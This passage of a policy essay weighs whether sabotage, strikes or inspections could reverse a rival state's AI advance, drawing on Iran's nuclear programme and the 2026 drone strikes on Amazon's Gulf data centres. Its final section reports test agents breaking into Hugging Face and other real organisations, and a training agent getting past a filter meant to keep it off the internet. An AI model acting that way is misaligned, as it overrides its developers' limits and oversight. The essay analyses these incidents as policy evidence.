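The IAEA estimated that by June 2025 Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to up to 60 percent (*IAEA Report*, Newsmax, 2026, reprinting Reuters). That would be enough for ten weapons if enriched further. Iran denied wanting any, and American intelligence agencies believed it had stopped work on a warhead in 2003. They also thought it could build a bomb in three to six months if it decided to.

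On 12 June the IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its obligations (The Jerusalem Post, *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UNSC*). The same day, Iran told the agency about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Inspectors were due to visit it on 13 June. Israel began bombing that morning, and the inspectors have never seen the plant (CNA, *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says*). The United States joined the bombing, striking Natanz, Isfahan and Fordow, an enrichment plant inside a mountain. The fighting lasted twelve days.

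The strikes destroyed or badly damaged the three Iranian enrichment plants known to be operating, but their effect on Iran's chances of building a bomb is disputed. The White House said that the strikes had "obliterated" the facilities. American intelligence found a much smaller effect, according to The Straits Times' *US intelligence indicates limited new damage to Iran’s nuclear programme, sources say*, a Reuters report based on three people familiar with the assessments. The assessments put the time Iran would need to build a bomb at nine months to a year, compared with an earlier estimate of three to six months, which means the attack had added three to nine months.

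On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel attacked Iran again, and the main fighting lasted until a truce on 7 April. American forces mostly hit conventional targets, although Israel struck several nuclear sites. The intelligence estimate did not change. Eric Brewer, who once led American assessments of Iran's programme, told Reuters that as far as anyone knew Iran still had all its nuclear material, probably in tunnels too deep for American bombs. Officials had considered sending troops to Isfahan to seize it.

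Ben-Yishai's *What Israel achieved in Iran, and what threats remain* (2026) estimates a far longer delay, three to five years, while accepting that the uranium is still there. The two estimates may measure different things, since Iran could need years to rebuild an enrichment industry but only months to make one bomb from the uranium it already has. The shorter figure matters more to a government that fears a first bomb. In August, Ynetnews' *Five months into US-Israeli strike campaign, Iran's nuclear program remains a threat* (2026) reported that experts considered the key sites badly damaged but thought Iran might still hold enough uranium for up to ten bombs.

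The intelligence figure may also understate what the attacks achieved. Israel killed leading Iranian nuclear scientists, and David Albright, a former inspector, told Reuters that their deaths made it much less certain that an Iranian bomb would work. "I think everyone agrees knowledge can't be bombed," he said, "but know-how certainly can be destroyed." Marco Rubio, the secretary of state, argued that Iran would struggle to protect a rushed attempt to build a bomb now that it had lost so much of its air defence. Both arguments have some merit, but Rubio's requires the United States to detect the attempt in time, and the attacks have made that harder.

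Before June 2025, inspectors were visiting Iranian facilities almost daily. By that November the IAEA had "lost continuity of knowledge" of Iran's stockpile, according to its report, quoted in Los Angeles Times' *U.N. watchdog hasn’t been able to verify Iran’s stockpile* (2025). Iran let inspectors into some undamaged sites but kept them out of the bombed ones. In February 2026 the agency could report only that satellite images showed vehicles coming and going at the entrance to the Isfahan tunnels. In September attention turned to another underground site, Pickaxe Mountain, which President Trump had repeatedly threatened to strike, according to Al-Monitor's *Could Iran’s nuclear ambitions harden as war escalates?* (2026).

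The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked* reported on 13 November 2026 that the IAEA still could not locate the 440.9 kilograms, or another 8,599.6 kilograms of less enriched uranium. Talks on limiting the programme had never properly started, and the United States was offering $20 million for information about Iran's nuclear work. In September the IAEA's board had referred Iran to the Security Council for the first time in twenty years. Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections* reported that inspectors got into the Bushehr power plant that month but nowhere else.

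Iran blames the attacks for its refusal to allow inspections. Mehr News Agency's *Iran rules out IAEA inspection amid continued US threats* quotes its envoy in Vienna as saying that Iran would not accept "being bombed on the one hand" while the agency demanded details of its sites on the other. On 29 November its nuclear chief said that Iran had built underground sites because the United States and Israel were threatening to attack, according to The Times of Israel's *Iran says UN watchdog cannot demand inspections without condemning strikes* (2026). These explanations are self-serving, and Iran was hiding nuclear work long before anyone bombed it, but the attacks do give it a reason to refuse inspections. Both rounds followed IAEA findings, so a government in Iran's position could reasonably fear that whatever it shows inspectors will become a target. An AI power that expected sabotage would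 have the same reason to refuse.

### How far these cases apply to AI

| Case | How good the evidence was | Response | Delay | Nuclear-armed target? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet ICBMs, 1957–72 | Far too alarming, until satellites corrected it | More American missiles, then an agreed freeze | None | Yes |
| China, 1963–64 | Right about the aim, wrong about the material and the date | Studied an attack, then accepted the bomb | None | No |
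| Osirak, 1981 | The reactor was known; its purpose was disputed | Air strike | Disputed | No |
| Iraq, 2003 | Wrong | Invasion | None; the programme had ended in 1991 | No |
| Stuxnet, before 2010 | Good enough to target particular machines | Covert sabotage | Two years at most | No |
| Iran, since June 2025 | Good before the strikes, poor since | Two rounds of air strikes | Three to nine months (US intelligence) or three to five years (Ben-Yishai) | No |

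The most serious limit on the comparison, shown in the last column, is that nobody in these cases attacked a state that could reply with nuclear weapons. The United States and China could both do so, which makes the Soviet build-up the closest match to a confrontation between them over AI. Washington chose to tolerate that build-up, which is consistent with the theory of preventive war and with the low odds that Burdette and Demelash give a war over AGI.

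There are also very few cases, and anyone choosing them knows how they turned out. Fuhrmann's *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs* surveys the occasions on which states bombed or considered bombing nuclear facilities and finds that such attacks are relatively rare. In 2007 Israel destroyed a reactor that Syria was secretly building, and Syria is not known to have built another. A list with Syria in place of Osirak would make preventive strikes look considerably better. The Belfer Center brief claims only that air strikes do not *always* produce the desired result, which is about as much as a record this short can support.

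Uranium is also much easier to define than an AI capability. Inspectors can weigh it and measure its enrichment, so the IAEA can report Iran's stockpile to a tenth of a kilogram. In the volume by Kreps and colleagues, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe note that nuclear technology occupies a narrow niche and has infrastructure that outsiders can observe. Because AI is dual-use, inspectors would have to examine a state's economic and military secrets to tell civilian from military use. Vaynman and Volpe call this a "dead zone" for arms control.

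Iran is an easier case than AI would be because its uranium was measurable, inspectors had been counting it for years, and the attackers had overwhelming air superiority over a country with no nuclear weapons. Even so, seventeen months after the first strikes, nobody outside Iran could say where the uranium was.

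## Whether an AI advance could be reversed

Iran lost its enrichment plants to bombing but kept its uranium and most of its knowledge. A government trying to undo a rival's AI advance could face the same problem, because an advance has several parts and an attack on one may barely affect the others. Much depends on what the government would settle for. It might accept delaying a project, want to destroy a capability the rival already has, or insist on full reversal and a return to the earlier balance, which is roughly what Kennedy got in Cuba.

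### What an attack or an agreement could remove

| Part of the advance | What could go | What would probably stay |
|---|---|---|
| Computing sites | Buildings, power supply and cooling | The ability to build more |
| Chips | Any that an attacker can reach or a government agrees to give up | Factories and suppliers that can replace them |
| Model weights | Every copy that someone can find | Any copy that nobody has declared |
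| Algorithms | Very little | Papers, code and memories |
| Trained staff | A particular team | What its members know |

Sites are easy to hit and seem slow to replace, since Huawei spent twenty months on its first building at Horinger. Chips are harder to make than buildings, and few companies can produce the ones that run the best models. A state that lost its chips and could not buy more would therefore take longer to recover than one that lost only buildings.

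Model weights are easy to hide. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes and fits on a portable drive. A state could delete the model from all its data centres and keep a copy in a safe, and nobody outside could prove that it had. But the copy is useless until someone loads it onto a large number of chips, so most proposals for halting AI focus on the chips.

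Algorithms are even harder to take away. Researchers publish many of them and take the rest with them when they change employers. Even just knowing that a method works helps a rival decide what to try. If OpenAI's computers had been destroyed after it released its first reasoning model, DeepSeek would still have known that such models were possible.

It is less certain whether losing staff would reverse an advance. Albright argued about Iran that an attacker can destroy know-how even if knowledge survives, and this should also be true of an AI laboratory where a few people know how to keep a huge training run going. It becomes less true as AI systems take over the research, because more of the know-how is then in the weights, which the rival can copy. An intelligence recursion would therefore become harder to undo the longer it went on.

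### The case that sabotage would work

The defenders of MAIM do not promise to reverse an AI advance. Hendrycks and colleagues expect a stalemate that postpones superintelligence, and they argue that a state can impose one because frontier AI depends on large concentrations of computing power. Nobody can currently defend an above-ground data centre against hypersonic missiles. Building one underground would take three to five times as long as ordinary construction, or five to eight years at Horinger's pace, and could push the cost of a project into the hundreds of billions of dollars. Engineers would also have to cool the world's largest supercomputer underground, and they could hardly expand it if the next model needed ten times as many chips. The site would still be vulnerable to spies, hackers and disloyal employees.

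This argument is strong for any single site, but a great power has many. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr argued in a 2025 essay that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons, and Mazarr has since restated the argument. They also pointed out that a state that reached superintelligence before it was attacked could probably prevent the attack altogether.

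The two sides of this debate disagree partly because they are counting different targets. An attacker would need to hit hundreds of sites to cripple a country's AI industry, but perhaps only one to interrupt a particular training run. The rival could then continue the run more slowly at its other sites. The concentration of computing therefore supports the claim that sabotage can delay a project, but the number of sites is a good reason to doubt that it can destroy a country's AI capability.

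Covert attacks avoid the risk of open war, but Mueller observes in the volume by Kreps and colleagues that attacks small enough to conceal may also be too small to achieve much. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum write in *Against racing to AGI* (2025) that very few cyberattacks have had a large effect, even in wars involving states with strong cyber forces. They add that a leading AI project could use its own models to find and repair the flaws that attackers rely on. If that worked, missiles would be the only threat left, and MAIM would become much more dangerous when its threats mattered most.

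### How much time an attack could buy

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think deterrence could slow AI development but find it implausible that deterrence would halt it permanently. Better algorithms, better chip designs and methods for spreading a training run over several sites do not depend on a big cluster of chips in one place. Given enough time, a state could use these advances to pass the old frontier without any site large enough to be an obvious target.

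A simple calculation gives a sense of the delay. Suppose an attack destroys a share *f* of a rival's computing, the rival replaces none of it, and its software becomes *g* times as efficient each year. The rival will again be able to train the model it could have trained on the day of the attack after

ln(1/(1 − *f*)) / ln *g* years

| Share of computing destroyed | Software gains 2× a year | 3× a year | 10× a year |
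|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 12 months | 8 months | 4 months |
| 90% | 40 months | 25 months | 12 months |
| 99% | 80 months | 50 months | 24 months |

If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, the rate some researchers use, destroying nine-tenths of a great power's computing would set it back about two years. The delay could be longer, because researchers would have fewer chips for testing ideas and so would find fewer improvements, or shorter, because the country would start replacing its chips at once.

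Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum suggest that people could use a two-year delay to develop better safety techniques and prepare society for advanced AI. A much shorter delay might restore the balance between the rivals for a while, since a follower who is six months behind can catch up if the leader loses eight months.

But the leader would presumably hit back. If each side destroyed half of the other's computing, both would lose about eight months and the gap would stay about the same. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr noted that the weaker side might still like that exchange, as a chess player likes trading a rook for a queen. An attack that looks like a way to restore the balance could then start a series of attacks in which each side destroys whatever the other values most.

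The calculation also concerns the next model, but the model that a state fears may already exist. Destroying most of the rival's chips would then reduce its capability without eliminating it. In the illustration by Hendrycks and colleagues, an attack that destroyed nine-tenths of the chips would leave 1,000 of the 10,000 AI copies, which could nominally do the work of 100,000 researchers.

### The strikes on Amazon's data centres

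No state was known to have attacked a large data centre until 1 March 2026, when Iranian drones hit two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and damaged a third in Bahrain. The United States and Israel had attacked Iran the day before. Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers* describes this as the first confirmed military attack on a major cloud company. Iran's Revolutionary Guard said it chose the Bahrain site because Amazon ran computing for the American military there, and Amazon would not discuss the claim.

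Amazon divides each region into zones, groups of data centres far enough apart that the region can keep running if it loses one. The drone strikes knocked out two of the three zones in the Emirates. According to Reuters' *Amazon cloud unit's data centers in UAE, Bahrain damaged in drone strikes*, the company first expected restoration to take at least a day, then warned that recovery would be "prolonged" because of the structural damage, the water used to put out the fires and the loss of power.

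A second site in Bahrain was damaged in April. In mid-September, Hindustan Times' *The Gulf’s AI Nightmare Came Courtesy of an Iranian Drone* (2026) reported that Amazon's data centres in Bahrain and the United Arab Emirates were still offline. That week Amazon announced that it could not recover data stored only in one of the Emirati zones. InfoQ's *AWS Cannot Restore Data Held Only in Damaged Middle East Availability Zones* (2026) reports that the damage in Bahrain covered several zones and exceeded what Amazon had designed its services to withstand. Amazon was replacing the equipment in the Emirates but had not said when it would finish. Customers in Bahrain must wait until early 2027 for the next update, according to EnterpriseAM's *Gulf champions and Western firms are staying the course on AI infrastructure* (2026).

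A few drones put data centres out of action for more than seven months, which supports Hendrycks and colleagues on how vulnerable such buildings are. The attack did far less damage to the work done in them. AP's *Iranian strikes on Amazon data centers highlight industry’s vulnerability to physical disasters* (2026) found the early disruption limited and local. Amazon told Haranas (*AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes*, 2026) that most customers had re-established themselves in other regions by September, using backups or data they could still copy. Amazon's cloud business took in $42.2 billion in the quarter after the strikes, a record annual rate.

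Builders in the Gulf have also adapted. EnterpriseAM reports that construction continued on more than $100 billion of AI projects, although insurance became much more expensive, and that the Emirates were considering spreading a planned five-gigawatt AI campus across the country. In The National's *Oracle opening more data centres in UAE and Saudi Arabia* (2026), an executive says Oracle has added sites since the attacks but is reluctant to disclose all their locations in case "bad actors" find out. Iran's attack made the region's remaining computing harder to find and may make it harder to hit.

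These were cloud facilities, and a company training a frontier model might recover less easily. A bank with a backup can move to a server in another country in an afternoon. A training run may need tens of thousands of chips that work closely together, and no other site may have enough free. Engineers save copies of a model as it trains, so they would probably lose time but not the model. Iran was also already at war when it struck an American company's buildings in two small countries without nuclear weapons, so its experience is weak evidence of what would follow an attack on a data center in Tennessee or Inner Mongolia.

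### What inspectors would have to check

If force can mostly just delay a rival's AI advance, the alternative is to persuade the rival to give it up and let others check that it has. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) write that an adversary would need to believe two things to trust a state's promise that its AI lacks dangerous capabilities. The AI systems the adversary knows about must be as harmless as the state claims, and there must be no powerful systems it does not know about.

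Inspectors would find it difficult to confirm that a known model is safe or that a country has no unknown systems. Developers can train a model to refuse dangerous requests, but anyone who has the weights can undo that training at little expense, so a model that passed an inspection could fail it days later. To rule out unknown systems, inspectors would have to account for most of the country's computing. To confirm a reversal, they would also have to establish that no copy of the abandoned model survives, which they could not do by searching.

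Inspections of this kind would expose a state's economic and military secrets, which would put them in what Vaynman and Volpe call the "dead zone". States could let the IAEA into their nuclear power plants because the inspectors learned little about their armed forces. An inspector checking a general-purpose AI model would probably need to see its algorithms and training data, and how the state uses it. Vaynman and Volpe think the risk of revealing this much would outweigh the benefits of mutual restraint.

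Vaynman and Volpe propose that the leading states and companies form a cartel and agree to make military AI recognisably different, for instance by running it on separate hardware or giving it technical markers that civilian models lack. They cite long-range rockets as a precedent. In the 1960s the superpowers deployed missiles and space launchers in much the same way, but by the 1970s they had put the missiles in hardened silos and kept the launchers above ground, so anyone could tell them apart. Making military AI distinct in this way might help inspectors count AI-guided weapons, but it would not help them confirm that a laboratory had stopped training a new model. Vaynman and Volpe also assume that the major powers will reach each milestone at nearly the same time, so they leave out the crisis in the Cuban analogy, where one power approaches decisive AI before its rival.

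The best reply to doubts about verification is that inspectors may not need to understand a model if they can monitor the computing behind it. A complete halt is the simplest to verify. A data center that draws almost no electricity is not training a model, and a meter can show this without revealing any code. But the same data center may also serve hospitals and banks, which a shutdown would cut off. A state that wanted to keep those services running would need to let inspectors look more closely, giving up some secrecy to limit the economic loss.

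Between those extremes, chips could supply much of the evidence. Hendrycks and colleagues say that signal delays could locate a chip to within tens or hundreds of kilometres, and that cameras with anti-tamper seals could confirm that declared chips are still in place. If a state secretly used 1 percent of a site's chips for a forbidden project, inspectors who checked 300 chips at random would have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one of them. But each chip would need to keep a record of its work that the state could not forge. Patell and Guest say the technology for verifying such claims is at a relatively early stage, and they cite an estimate that one proposed type of hardware safeguard could still need several years of development.

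Hendrycks and colleagues also suggest that AI systems could do the inspecting. An AI would read the code and commands at a site and report only whether the site was creating a forbidden model, and the operators could then wipe the inspecting AI. This would answer Vaynman and Volpe, because no person from the other side would see anything secret. But both governments would have to trust the AI, and each might suspect the other of tampering with it. Hendrycks and colleagues call the idea speculative.

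None of this deals with chips that inspectors have never been shown. The gap between ChinaTalk's high and low estimates of China's computing equals the capacity of 37 sites like Horinger, so inspectors starting today would not know how many chips to look for. They could track new chips much better if the makers recorded every sale, and the old ones would slowly wear out or become obsolete. An agreement made years before a crisis could therefore rest on fairly good records, unlike one made in thirteen days.

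### Living with a rival's advance

Because reversal looks difficult, several writers have asked whether states could make a rival's advance tolerable instead. Patell and Guest consider how the United States might reassure others that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival, even if it could. They call this "restraint", and its purpose is to give adversaries less reason to attack while the AI is being developed.

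The commitment problem makes it hard for the United States to reassure other countries that it would not use AI to dominate them. It could publicly promise to respect their sovereignty, but American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to an enemy, and foreign governments could do little to a state that already dominated them. It could spend heavily on a gesture of goodwill, but a government that secretly planned to dominate would be just as willing to pay, since it would gain even more than a sincere one from being left alone to develop the AI. Even a sincere government might change its mind, or lose an election, before the AI was ready.

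Patell and Guest see more promise in arrangements that would penalize aggression or make it impossible. The United States could place assets in escrow and lose them if it broke its word, though it is hard to think of assets worth more than world domination. It could also build its AI systems to refuse to help dominate another country. But developers cannot yet make models refuse reliably, and a model that only did ordinary science might still invent the feared weapon. Every later model that the AI helped build would also have to refuse.

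They conclude that it would be very hard to convince a state of American restraint if it was sure the United States would get decisive AI. A state with doubts would be easier to reassure. In the earlier numerical example, a state attacks if it is at least 37 percent sure that its rival is making the leap, so one that was 45 percent sure would attack. If American promises convinced it of a one-in-four chance that Washington would never use the advantage, the danger would fall to about 34 percent, and it would wait. Weak promises can therefore be enough if the adversary was already close to undecided about attacking.

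Mazarr uses "restraint" to mean his proposed promise not to attack a rival's AI programme. He admits that there is too little trust for promises to achieve much alone, so he relies mainly on resilience: hiding and dispersing data centres, protecting infrastructure, improving cybersecurity and preparing society to function through disruption. He argues that MAIM reverses the logic of nuclear deterrence, because each superpower was safe in the Cold War when it knew the other could not disarm it with a first strike, whereas MAIM depends on both sides being ready to strike first.

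The strategy that Frelinger and Mueller call AGI Rideout has a similar purpose. The United States would focus on avoiding disaster during the transition and keeping as many options open as possible afterwards, whoever was ahead. It would not try to win the race or slow it.

Both strategies are easier to carry out than reversal, because a state can make its own society more resilient without anyone's consent. They also suit a world in which advantages from AI arrive slowly and unevenly, as Mazarr expects. They offer much less protection against decisive AI, which by definition resilience cannot withstand. Mazarr also wants each side to know as much as possible about the other's AI, but if both hide and scatter their data centres, each will know less and may imagine the worst.

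### Work that stopped and started again

AI developers showed in 2026 that they can stop work quickly when they want to. In July, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Path to Astra* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a two-week pause in some of the company's reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model improves by trial and reward. OpenAI kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August, and began releasing GPT-6 Astra six days after restarting that run.

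After finding that its models had broken into real organisations during tests, Anthropic had also halted outside cyber evaluations and paused its riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks, as it explained on 31 August in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. It released a new model, Claude Fable 5.1, the next day.

OpenAI's next pause was wider. The Press Trust of India reported that on 20 September an agent in a training run had got past a filter meant to keep it off the internet. OpenAI then said it would "pause all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use" for its most capable models. According to the Associated Press, it would resume only when it was confident in additional safeguards. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported on 28 September that OpenAI had also shelved the October release of its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra.

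These pauses weaken the claim that competition makes stopping impossible. Two rivals halted valuable work within weeks of each other, with no government forcing them. But they halted only part of their work and kept the chips, weights and staff, so they could restart whenever they chose. Their competitors did not wait, and Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September while OpenAI was still deciding when it would be safe to continue. A pause can therefore narrow a lead, but it restores the earlier balance only if it lasts, and the side that paused decides how long it lasts.

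Outsiders also had to take the companies' word for most of it. Amodei has proposed that independent evaluators work inside the laboratories, and Anthropic and OpenAI have committed to this. These evaluators could confirm a pause to the American public, and perhaps to Washington. But Beijing would have little reason to believe evaluators admitted by American companies unless it had a say in choosing them.

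### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The two governments have at least begun to talk. Washington announced the incident channel and the dialogue on 25 September, after a meeting between Trump and Xi. It calls the talks a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and says both sides accepted the term, but China's statement the next day called them the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", according to The Express Tribune. China may have avoided the word "superintelligence" only out of diplomatic caution, but the omission could also mean that it will be slow to accept limits on the technology.

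As of early October 2026, neither government had announced inspections, a limit on computing or a way to verify a halt. The Associated Press reported that on 29 September Trump promised Americans he would never "stifle" AI.

The incident channel could still be useful in a crisis. Before responding to a failed training run in Inner Mongolia, Chinese officials could ask whether the Americans had sabotaged it. If OpenAI paused again, American officials could explain why. Each side would have to decide whether to believe the other's explanation, and the channel so far includes no way to check it.
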